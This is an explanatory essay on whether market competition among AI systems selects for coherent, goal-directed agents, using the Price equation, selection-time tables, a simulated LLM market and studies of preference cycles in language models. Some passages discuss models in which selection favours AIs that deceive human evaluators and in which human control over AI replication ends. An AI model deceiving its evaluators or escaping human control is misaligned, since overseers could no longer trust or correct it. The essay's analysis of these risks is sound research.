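# Strength and speed of competitive selection among frontier AI systems

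## The claim that competition makes AI systems coherent

Competitive selection among AI systems is the change in the mix of systems in use that results when some gain users, money or copies faster than others. Writers on the long-term risks of AI disagree about what this process favours. Some expect it to favour consistency. They think a system whose parts work against each other wastes resources and loses out to rivals, until the systems still in use all act as if each had one consistent goal. Others have proposed building advanced AI out of many limited parts, so that the whole need not have such a goal. Any safety this design offers lasts only as long as people keep using it, so the strength and speed of selection matter.

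### Composite systems and coherence

A composite system joins several models, agents or services, with no single part deciding how the whole behaves. One example is a purchasing service that orders parts for a factory. A planner works out what the factory needs and by when, a search agent finds suppliers, a negotiator bargains with them, and a checker can block an order. The planner gives most weight to speed, the negotiator to cost, and the checker to the risk that a supplier fails to deliver.

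Companies already sell such composite systems. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe their firm's product, in which more than 50 specialised agents work as planners, executors and critics. The designers gave the agents common goals but opposing incentives, and a critic can veto work. The firm reports that the checks caught over 90% of errors before a user saw them, with an overhead of 38.6% across 522 production sessions. Other composites are much less organised. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), the agents in many current systems exchange messages but have no shared model of goals, resources or dependencies.

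Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use "coherence" for output that all the rival agents accept. In the debate about selection, the word means how well a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences across tasks and over time. The usual standard is expected utility. A system that meets it behaves as if it gave each outcome o a number u(o), weighted that number by the outcome's probability under action a, and took the action with the largest total, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o).

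The purchasing service can miss this standard without any part malfunctioning. Suppose that on Monday the planner prevails, and the service pays $300 extra to get a part two days sooner. On Tuesday the negotiator prevails, and the service accepts a two-day delay on an equally urgent part to save $100. Over the two orders the factory is $200 poorer and has gained no time. Refusing both deals would have dominated what the service did, in the sense that *There are no coherence theorems* spells out: one strategy dominates another if the other is worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. (As its title suggests, the essay disputes how much any theorem proves about such losses.)

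The receipts alone do not settle whether the service was incoherent, since Monday's part may really have been more urgent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued more generally that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts this but replies that coherence concerns behaviour together with the preferences behind it. Grace gives the example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars stand still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

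Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's LessWrong post, objected that nobody has a good account of what "preferences" are inside a real agent, so in practice one again has to infer them from behaviour. This objection is weaker for composites than for single models, because an engineer can read the negotiator's instructions and see how much weight they give to cost, though not how the underlying model interprets them.

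Beyond coherence, a system can also have a unified goal, which is an aim that the whole system pursues and that some part of it represents. Engineers could tune the planner and the negotiator separately until both, in effect, price a day's delay at $100. The service's trade-offs between cost and speed would then be coherent, but no component would represent an aim for the service as a whole. The reverse also happens, as when a planner is instructed to keep the factory supplied at the lowest cost and passes that instruction to every other part, but the system still makes conflicting purchases.

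### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (K. Eric Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for expecting composites. Drexler starts from tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. A client can hand each task to a service, defined on the forum LessWrong as a system that does a bounded job with bounded resources in bounded time. Broad services call on narrower ones. Drexler treats general intelligence as the capacity to keep developing new services, and other services do this work by proposing designs, writing code, testing it and trying to break it.

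Drexler grants that each of these parts may be rational. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. An agent can meet these conditions trivially, by doing nothing or by acting only once. But a system made of rational parts need not be rational as a whole. There is no canonical way to combine several utility functions into one, and in some games rational players reach an outcome that all of them like less than another possible outcome. Some services oppose each other by design, as when one proposes a plan and another looks for its faults. Modelling two competing services as a single agent also leaves out a client's option to consult one and then the other.

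In the report, Drexler argues that military and economic rivals want results, and that this demand does not in itself require an agent with open-ended goals of its own. His argument contradicts the claim that selection favours unified systems, or at least shifts the burden of proof to those who make it. However, he also accepts that evolutionary pressure can turn lesser components into powerful agents, and he predicts that someone will build general agents unless others actively prevent it.

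Drexler's emphasis on distinct, specialised systems has dated, because a single language model can now act as planner, negotiator and checker under three different prompts, which makes merging the roles easier than it looked in 2019. But the expectation of many interacting agents has persisted. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites a forecast by Evans and colleagues that future intelligence explosions will come from complex multi-agent systems rather than from one isolated machine.

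### The claim in steps

Set out in order, the claim runs:

1. An incoherent system loses value, because it pays for things it then gives up or because its parts undo one another's work.
2. Customers notice the loss in the price or quality of what they receive, or rivals notice it and take advantage.
3. The losing systems shrink as users and money leave them, or their makers rebuild them.
4. The systems that remain in use are more coherent than the earlier mix.

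The loss of value in step 1 is plausible as a tendency. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the core business. Even without sabotage, much of the effort cancels out. But disagreement among parts can also be useful. The agents that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe routinely obstruct each other, and the firm presents the errors they catch as worth the added cost. The firm's figures come from the seller itself and measure errors rather than sales, but they show how a design with internal conflict could gain customers.

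The factory in the example would find the loss hard to notice. It can compare its monthly bill and delivery record with a rival's offer, but $200 lost between Monday and Tuesday looks much like bad luck with suppliers. Step 3 also combines two processes that may run at very different speeds. An engineer might rewrite the negotiator's instructions in an afternoon, while a customer bound by a contract may need a year to leave.

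Step 4 reaches a conclusion about coherence, and it takes another argument to get from coherence to a unified goal. Grace guesses that reform usually leaves an agent close to where it began but less conflicted, so it wastes less and pushes harder towards whatever it was already pursuing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that evolved agents such as humans have many values and shift between them as circumstances change, and that an AI obsessed with one goal would stay confined to a very small niche. This is a reason to doubt that markets reward single-mindedness, but a weaker reason to doubt that they reward coherence, because a consistent set of preferences can cover many values and depend on circumstances. For example, someone who eats freely when hungry and remembers their diet afterwards may still have consistent preferences.

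### Three routes to coherence

Even if incoherence puts an agent at a disadvantage, AI systems will become more coherent only if someone or something responds to that disadvantage. Grace names three main ways this could happen. The agent may reform its own preferences, its makers or selection procedures that reward success may favour coherent designs, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

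Self-reform is the oldest of these ideas in the AI literature. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a system able to modify itself would find and fix every weakness that could lose it resources, such as circular preferences that send it round in a loop. It would therefore become a rational economic agent, whatever its original design. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, extends the argument to composite agents.

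In one example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both would welcome the result. They can fix this with a contract made in advance, under which John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. They set the two probabilities so that they eat anchovy exactly as often as before, but mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Once no such bargain remains, the pair chooses as a single utility maximiser would.

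The paper presents this as a sketch and lists ways it could fail, including different beliefs about which offers will come and a breakdown in bargaining. The two men have become coherent as a pair while still wanting different pizzas, so even a successful contract need not give every part of a system the same aim.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page from the research group that published Grace's post, lists roughly what it would take for a real system to make itself coherent. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of loss must motivate the system to become coherent. The system must also be able to alter its own preferences. The purchasing service probably fails this last condition, since its parts cannot rewrite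 their own instructions unless an engineer lets them. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that an agent might judge the change too dangerous, because it could irrevocably lose values. The case study also notes that humans are not fully rational and still mostly avoid losing money repeatedly to the same trick, so an AI with similar skill would face only weak pressure to become more rational.

Makers can act where the system cannot, but they and owners push it towards what they want. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be entirely consistent, with a taste that depends on the day of the week, but the owner still has a reason to change it. Pressure from makers and owners produces coherence only so far as they are coherent themselves. If the factory's finance and production departments disagree about what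 a day's delay costs, a purchasing service that serves both well may reproduce the disagreement.

Omohundro observed that evolution favours rationality only in situations that actually occur, whereas a self-improving system can also prepare for situations that have not yet occurred. Omohundro's example was a bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month. If the birds' world had been full of such bumpers, males that ignored them would have out-reproduced it, but nothing had selected against the habit. Market competition resembles evolution in this respect, because it penalises only the inconsistencies that real orders expose. Grace worked mainly with self-reform, expected the other routes to coherence to be similar, and admitted to not having thought them through. The numbered claim above depends on those other routes.

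### A pressure above zero

AI Impacts concludes only that systems which already have something like preferences seem to face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directed behaviour as well. Its page adds that, for all anyone knows, this pressure acts "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Grace was the page's main author, so it restates the view in the post more than it confirms it. However, Shah, the critic the post was replying to, read the summary and approved it. In their exchange, Grace distinguished weakly having goals (some drive towards something, at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). They agreed that a force pulls systems from weakly having goals towards strongly having them, and that its strength along the way is unclear. It might be substantial almost from the start, or faint until a system is already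 close to strongly having goals.

Human history is one reason to think competition can be slow to produce coherence. Grace notes that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but warns against relying on this example, because engineers have taken only decades to build machines that do what biological and cultural evolution took far longer to achieve.

The claim that competitive pressure toward coherence is above zero is compatible with almost any forecast. The pressure is above zero whether coherent systems gain 1% on their rivals every week or every ten years. The coherence arguments don't establish how strong the pressure is or how soon it changes the mix of systems in use.

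The timing matters because AI systems are becoming more capable in the meantime. A dangerous capability level is one at which a system could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if it acted against its operators' intentions. A composite can reach such a level while its parts still conflict; Drexler warned that services without any unified goal could empower bad actors. If composites reached that level in three years and selection took thirty to make them coherent, the first dangerous systems would still be divided, and any protection that division gives would be in place when people first needed it. If selection took only one year, that protection would be largely gone before the danger arrived.

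## How to measure the strength of selection

Comparing the time selection needs with the time before AI becomes dangerous requires a measure of selection's strength. The change in a trait's average is a misleading measure because it can include changes that selection didn't cause. Suppose the average coherence of the AI systems in use rises over a year. Customers may have switched to more coherent products, which is competitive selection. Or engineers may have rewritten the products customers were already using, which is transmission change, meaning change in a trait between a system and its successor. Biologists have the same problem with parents and offspring, and since the 1970s they have handled it with an equation that George Price devised.

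### The Price equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation from little more than bookkeeping. Let q_i be product i's share of all use, z_i its coherence score, and w_i its growth factor over one period, so that 1.2 means growth of 20%. The average growth factor is w̄ = Σ q_i w_i, and the average score is z̄ = Σ q_i z_i. One period later, product i's line holds the share q_i′ = q_i w_i / w̄, and its current version scores z_i′ = z_i + Δz_i. The average score has therefore changed by

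Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i.

Writing z_i + Δz_i in place of z_i′ splits this into two sums:

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ Δz_i.

In the first sum, q_i′ − q_i equals q_i (w_i / w̄ − 1), so the whole sum comes to (Σ q_i w_i z_i − w̄ z̄) / w̄. The part in brackets is the covariance of growth and score: the average of their product minus the product of their averages. In the second sum, q_i′ equals q_i w_i / w̄, so that sum is the average of w_i Δz_i divided by w̄. The result is

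Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄.

The first term, selection, is positive when products with higher scores grow faster. The second, transmission, is the difference in score between each product and its successor, with fast-growing products counting for more.

Suppose three purchasing services divide a market as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Product | Share now | Coherence score | Growth factor | Share one period later |
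|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The average score starts at 0.61. After one period, C has taken five percentage points of share from B, and the average has risen to 0.625. The formula gives the same increase. The average of w times z is 0.75 and the product of the averages is 1.2 × 0.61 = 0.732, so the covariance is 0.018, and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.015. Product A grew by 20% but gained no share, because the whole market also grew by 20%. Selection depends only on relative growth, so shares stay the same when every product grows at the same rate.

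If every maker now ships a successor that scores 0.1 higher, the transmission term is 0.1 and the average reaches 0.725. Selection accounts for about 13% of the total rise, though someone who saw only the two averages might attribute all of it to selection. If only C's maker had improved its system, redesign would have added 0.025, because C's line ends the period with a quarter of the market.

The two terms can also have opposite signs. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier article in Frank's series, describes this as a common situation in biology, in which selection improves a trait, transmission degrades it, and the two can reach a balance. If the makers in the example added features in a hurry and each successor lost 0.015 in coherence, average coherence would not change, even though the market favoured coherent products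 throughout.

Applying the equation to real data requires deciding what to count. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) names four elements: the unit of selection, the arena in which the units compete, the character of interest, and the target, which is the kind of success that serves as fitness. For AI, the choice of unit affects what counts as selection. A lineage is a series of models or products in which each inherits weights, data, training recipe or design from an earlier one. When a customer upgrades to the same maker's next version, the purchase contributes to transmission if the unit is the lineage, but counts as selection if the unit is the version and both versions are on sale. The choice of target also matters, because a cheap product can gain users and lose revenue in the same quarter.

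Gardner also describes how Price rewrote the selection term as a slope times a variance. The slope of the best-fitting straight line measures how much faster products grow for each extra point of score, and the variance measures how much their scores differ. In the example, the slope is steep, since an extra 0.1 of score goes with about 0.14 of extra relative growth, but the variance is only 0.011, so the average score hardly moves. If the makers copied one another until the gaps between their scores halved, the same slope would produce a quarter of the effect. Customers could therefore care a great deal about coherence and still select for it only weakly, because the products were much alike.

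### From one period to the next

Gardner argues that the equation's value lies in defining selection rather than predicting it. Some critics consider it empty, and Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. Frank accepts that the equation is a mathematical identity. Because it is an identity, it holds for any two populations connected by descent, but it cannot predict the result of several rounds of selection without further assumptions about growth and inheritance. Predicting the average score after a second quarter in the example (0.641) requires assuming that the three growth factors stay the same and that no maker redesigns anything.

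Those assumptions matter most where successors differ a lot from their predecessors. When offspring copy their parents exactly, average growth cannot fall, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops the assumption of exact copying and models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one receives. If each AI designs just one successor, there are no alternatives to select among, and growth can fall at every step, even towards zero. Harris gets a reliable upward trend only by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

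Growth factors may also depend on who else is in the market. For instance, an AI that does well by exploiting badly organised rivals will grow more slowly as those rivals disappear. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) models lineages that compete for computing capacity and includes a term for this feedback. Vallier proves that average performance keeps rising as long as the feedback stays smaller than the variance in performance, but the guarantee doesn't cover stronger feedback.

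### How long a trait takes to spread

If growth rates do hold steady and successors do inherit the trait, the timing is easy to work out. Let p be the share of systems in use that have the trait. These systems grow by a factor w₁ each period and the others by w₂. Each period therefore multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by w₁ / w₂. Selection strength is the logarithm of that ratio, s = ln(w₁ / w₂), so the log odds rise by s per period. A rise from 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, and the time needed is

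T = ln(81) / s ≈ 4.39 / s.

With a quarter as the period, this gives:

| s per quarter | How much faster systems with the trait grow | From 10% to 90% | From 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 439 quarters (110 years) | 679 quarters (170 years) |
| 0.05 | 5% | 88 quarters (22 years) | 136 quarters (34 years) |
| 0.1 | 11% | 44 quarters (11 years) | 68 quarters (17 years) |
| 0.5 | 65% | 9 quarters (2.2 years) | 14 quarters (3.4 years) |

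The time selection takes depends much more on a trait's advantage, s, than on its starting share. If the trait starts ten times rarer, selection takes about 50% longer, but if s is ten times smaller, it takes ten times as long. People who disagree about whether selection takes two years or twenty therefore mostly disagree about s.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds the same pattern for lineages in a randomly varying environment. When the better lineage starts out rare, the expected delay grows with log(1/initial share) divided by the lineage's advantage in log growth. The paper calls this the seed penalty. If no system starts with the trait, selection alone never produces it.

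They then allow the worse lineage to learn. In each generation it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes on the improvement. This limits the delay, however rare the better lineage is at the start. If the fraction is 20%, the gap shrinks to about a tenth in ten generations. But as the lineages become alike, the better one loses its growth advantage and selection weakens. In an industry where worse systems learn quickly, through their own training or because developers redesign them, one could measure very weak selection while the trait was spreading fast.

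### Whether selection can accumulate

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used Price's equation against the assumption that anything competing for limited resources will evolve. According to the essay, selection builds complex features only under seven conditions:

1. The things in question make copies of themselves.
2. They differ substantially in their characteristics.
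3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The characteristics and the reproduction stay correlated.
5. Descendants inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New individuals often make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of this continues through many rounds.

DNA meets these conditions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene with a 3% advantage that spreads over 768 generations, after which another gene can build on it. The log odds of carrying the gene rise by about 23 in that time, which is roughly enough to take it from 1 carrier in 100,000 to 99,999 in 100,000. A gene can last that long because cells copy DNA with only about one error per hundred million bases per generation.

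Corporations compete, fail, and now and then spin off new firms, but they meet few of the other conditions. A spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, since much of a firm's character comes from its leading people and a chief executive cannot divide in two. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, no more than four generations of selection can add up. Yudkowsky compares bankruptcy to the fate of stars. A star that explodes young is less likely to be there when someone looks up, so the visible stars tend to be long-lived ones. But no star hands its longevity on to others, and nobody expects stars to develop intricate parts that help them burn longer. On this view, the complicated features of successful firms come from the people who designed them, and bankruptcy contributes only a few bits of information. (A filter that removes half the candidates contributes one bit.)

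A commenter on the essay replied that these conditions may be necessary for complex structures, but that selection can have large effects without producing any. For example, engineers might build self-copying nanorobots with a circuit that stops the copying. If one robot loses the circuit, its descendants keep copying themselves and soon outnumber the rest. This takes one step of selection, and the only change is the loss of the circuit.

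For AI coherence, the commenter's point seems stronger than the seven conditions. Designers can sell coherent and incoherent systems side by side, and customers can then change the share of each in a single round. The conditions would matter again if no designer offered a system with a unified goal and competition had to produce one through small accidental changes, because that would need many rounds of accurate inheritance. Model weights can be copied more accurately than a firm can, but the next model is a new design and may inherit much or little from the last.

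Other commenters questioned whether firms are the right unit of selection. One pointed out that companies copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Another answered that American manufacturers had largely failed to copy statistical quality control for half a century, and the first commenter, who had called such copying likely, then called it only conceivable. A third, citing a book by Eric Beinhocker, suggested that markets select business plans, but someone objected that people copy plans too loosely. In AI, the closest equivalent to a business plan may be a training recipe or a prompt, which is text that anyone who obtains it can copy exactly.

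### Cowen's request for a model

Much of the argument about selection among AI systems has not used any growth factors. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. He was replying to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs and put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen wrote that economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models, and asked why nobody had built one for a question with the future of the world at stake.

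Cowen wanted any such model to include two things. First, people will use and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, much as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few people want a ruthless research assistant. Second, people can put AIs under the kind of contracts economists study, in which one party hires another to act for it. If AIs are indifferent to risk, such contracts might get as much from them as the owner could hope for. If they dislike risk, they will shirk to some extent, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them, which is a form of selection.

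Formal models published since then make the first point look less reassuring. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's growth beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours deception along with ability, so an AI that pleases its users may not serve them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model people who can reward helpful AI systems or restore them first after a failure. Helpfulness can then spread even though it slows an AI's growth in normal times, but only if people can identify helpful systems accurately enough and the AIs still depend on human help to recover.

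A favoured type can spread very slowly, though. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which human control over AI replication ends and the mix of systems shifts towards what selection now favours. The median time to get close to that new mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, where a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. At three months per cycle, the shortest they consider, 600 generations would last 150 years. Selection takes this long when the favoured type starts out rare or grows only slightly faster than its rivals. The parameters are illustrative and the trait is helpfulness rather than coherence, so the figures are not a forecast. None of these models fully answers Cowen, because they all assume the growth advantages instead of measuring them.

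### A simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which growth advantages emerge from the payment rules. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as 60494 × 65125 minus 15306 × 43936. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong.

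In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or a piece of one) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. Its replacement received a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same language model did the rewording, and it was told to vary the text but not what the market rewarded. The agents did not know the payment rule either, had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not adapt on purpose. In a neutral control without money, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and reworded copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

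| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per agent, first to last round | Agents replaced per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 |

Over 25 rounds, 0.74 replacements per round add up to about 18 agents, or 0.9 of the population. The fined agents went from failing most of the problems to solving nearly all of them in less than one complete turnover. The market that charged for tokens replaced its population about 2.5 times.

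The fine and the token charge each cost the average agent a little over 200 units per round at first. But a fined agent makes a profit once it gets more than 80% of its answers right, and the population passed that level. Under the token charge, an agent has to use fewer than 100 tokens to break even, and the average was still 160 in the last round, so bankruptcies continued. Turnover alone is a poor measure of selection, because the neutral control had no selection and still replaced as many agents as the token market did.

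The most striking result is that accuracy collapsed under the token charge, even though right and wrong answers both earned 100 units. Across the 1,751 agents that completed a task, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. A model that writes out its working makes fewer mistakes but uses more tokens. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. They share an underlying mechanism, so selection on one also changes the other. The token charge therefore made Cov(w, z) in Price's equation negative for accuracy. One surviving prompt from the token market began "You are a silent calculator", while one from the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

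Competition could affect coherence in the same indirect way. The critics and vetoes in the product that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe add to its running costs. If customers cared mainly about price, competition might remove them, leaving more unified systems in use even though no one had sought unity. It might just as well remove the planning that kept a system's choices consistent, which would make the system less coherent.

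Accuracy also rose in the control, from 38% to 67%, without any selection. This rise was large but, with only ten runs, not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The rewording step may be biased towards longer and more careful prompts, which would be a transmission effect. Such a bias would explain part of the rise to 94% in the fined market, and it would mean that accuracy under the token charge fell to 10% despite the bias. One cannot subtract the control's gain directly from the fined market's, because the control reworded 2.7 times as many prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues instead compare the final rounds, where accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the control, as did token use under the token charge. The higher token use under the fines did not (p = 0.212). They therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection.

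The agents' family trees also give a rough estimate of s. Each founding agent began with one of the 20 places. By the end, the descendants of the most successful founder held 93% of the places in the token market on average, which gives an s of about 0.22 per round. In the market with fines they held 47%, or about 0.11 per round. But in the control the leading founder's descendants reached 32%, which gives 0.09 per round even though the true value is zero. In any small population some lines grow by chance, and picking the most successful line afterwards makes its luck look like an advantage. Estimating s from the rise of today's leading AI product would carry the same risk.

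Real markets punish failure much less reliably than the experiment's market did. Under the fines, three wrong answers in a row were enough to bankrupt a new agent, whereas an AI company with investors and long contracts can sell a mediocre product for years. The experiment also gave the winners' prompts to newcomers, while real companies try to keep theirs secret. Buyers in the token market kept paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, which buyers who checked the answers would not do. Pilgrim and colleagues describe their market rules as simple rather than realistic. They used a single model, tuned some of the settings in a pilot, and suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens. A round has no length in days, so an s of 0.22 per round cannot be converted into a rate per quarter without data on how often real customers notice a failure and how many of them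 then leave.

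## What incoherence costs a system that deals with others

The classic argument that incoherence costs money is the money pump. A trader leads someone with circular preferences through a series of swaps, charging a small fee for each, until they hold what they started with, minus the fees. If incoherent AI systems lost money this way, coherent ones would grow faster, and one could begin to estimate s.

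### The money pump

Suppose the factory's purchasing service picks its bolt supplier by majority vote. The planner ranks three suppliers A, B, C, the negotiator ranks them B, C, A, and the checker ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies it to the people who rate chatbot answers during training. Three raters with consistent tastes can produce a cyclic group preference, which no scheme that gives each answer a single score can reproduce.

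A broker arranges supply contracts and charges $10 for each change. The service starts with supplier C.

1. The broker offers B instead of C. The service prefers B and pays $10.
2. The broker offers A instead of B. The service prefers A and pays $10.
3. The broker offers C instead of A. The service prefers C and pays $10.

The service now has the supplier it started with and $30 less. Its votes have not changed, so the broker can begin again. With a fee f and n swaps, the loss is

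L = f × n,

so 300 swaps would cost $3,000.

Ordinary business conditions limit n, although the formula does not. The broker first has to find the cycle, which is easy with three suppliers and harder with thousands of products. It must be able to supply all three options and make its trades before the votes change. It also needs a customer with no spending limit and no supervisor. A cap of $100 a month on switching fees stops the pump after ten swaps, and a bookkeeper who noticed three changes of bolt supplier in one morning would probably stop it sooner. The fee is limited too, because the service won't pay more for a swap than it thinks the swap is worth.

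An engineer can easily limit the service's losses by forbidding it to pay to return to any supplier it has already left, unless the terms have changed. Starting from C, the service then moves to B, moves to A, and refuses the third swap. With m suppliers it can lose at most m − 1 fees. The rule needs only a list of past suppliers. But it gives no part an aim for the whole service, and the three parts disagree as much as before. The service is still incoherent, since it has paid $20 to end up with A, which it ranks below C. If the engineer instead requires all three parts to agree to any change, the service makes no swaps here and loses nothing. (Like John and David with their pizza, it may then miss a series of changes that would have suited everyone.) Competition could therefore eliminate the loss without resolving the conflict between the parts.

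### Preference cycles in language models

A broker can run a money pump only on a system whose preferences contain cycles. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models for such cycles. They asked each model to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, and used sets of three portfolios to check whether a model that chose A over B and B over C also chose A over C. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, four models scored 1.000, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, and the next lowest was 0.957. If the score is the share of sets without a cycle, a broker picking sets at random would need about seven attempts on average to find a cycle in Haiku and about 23 in the next-worst model.

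Irrelevant details affected the choices much more. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two, the odds between those two shifted, and scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. They report that this mostly changed the strength of a model's preferences rather than their order, so it altered choices only when the model was close to indifferent. A nearly indifferent model would pay very little for a swap, which keeps f small.

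Moral choices look less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each about the violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of stories, giving 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these, a single ranking fitted the choices weakly, meaning that for every pair the model gave at least half its probability to the option ranked higher. Only 8 sets passed when the threshold was nine tenths. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

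The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Seven principles make 35 groups of three, and one cyclic group makes a whole set fail. If cycles occurred independently in 1.5% of groups, about 40% of sets would fail, which matches the observed share. Still, the order effect could be more useful to an exploiter than any cycle, because a seller who decides which option comes first doesn't have to find a cycle. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, and they note that models allowed to elaborate first have reached different conclusions.

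They also found that averages hide the problem. When they averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same tidy ranking, though the averaged ranking often matched none of the model's individual sets. Measuring the coherence of AI systems from such averages would overestimate it.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models whose weights are public and rejected the explanation that the remaining cycles are random noise around one true ranking. In one cycle, from dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one noisy ranking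 did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Chawla and colleagues mean this as a description of behaviour, not a claim about mechanisms inside the models. Even so, a single model can apparently behave like the purchasing service with its three voters, so a customer who replaced the planner, negotiator and checker with one model might still see cycles and gain no coherence. None of these three studies charged a model for going round a cycle, so they measure the opportunity for a money pump but not how much a model would lose to one.

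### Systems that search for weaknesses

The cost may be low only because few traders are looking for cycles yet. *Agency and Coherence*, a short online essay, argues that selection against incoherence grows stronger once coherent agents exist. Inanimate surroundings produce traps only at random, whereas coherent agents look for incoherent ones to exploit for their resources.

If the purchasing service deals with d trading partners a month, a fraction c of them hunt for cycles, and each hunter manages n swaps at fee f before someone intervenes, the service loses d × c × n × f a month. With 100 partners, five swaps and a $10 fee, it loses $50 a month if 1% of its partners are hunters and $2,500 if half of them are, even though its own behaviour is the same in both cases. An estimate of s from today's markets could therefore be far too low for a market full of capable agents.

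This seems to be the best reason to expect the pressure to rise, but several things limit that rise. Hunters will ignore inconsistencies that earn them less than they cost to find. A victim that adopts a rule against repeated swaps reduces n to almost nothing. And as victims repair themselves or leave the market, the hunters' income falls, a kind of feedback that Vallier's model includes.

Coherence may also slow an agent down. A commenter on the essay compared an agent that never errs with one that takes an incoherent step 1% of the time but works 1% faster. The faster agent has a just over even chance (0.99 to the power of 68) of completing 68 steps without a slip, so the commenter reckoned that it wins on average in tasks up to that length. The commenter accepted that this calculation no longer holds once a coherent agent is there to exploit the slips.

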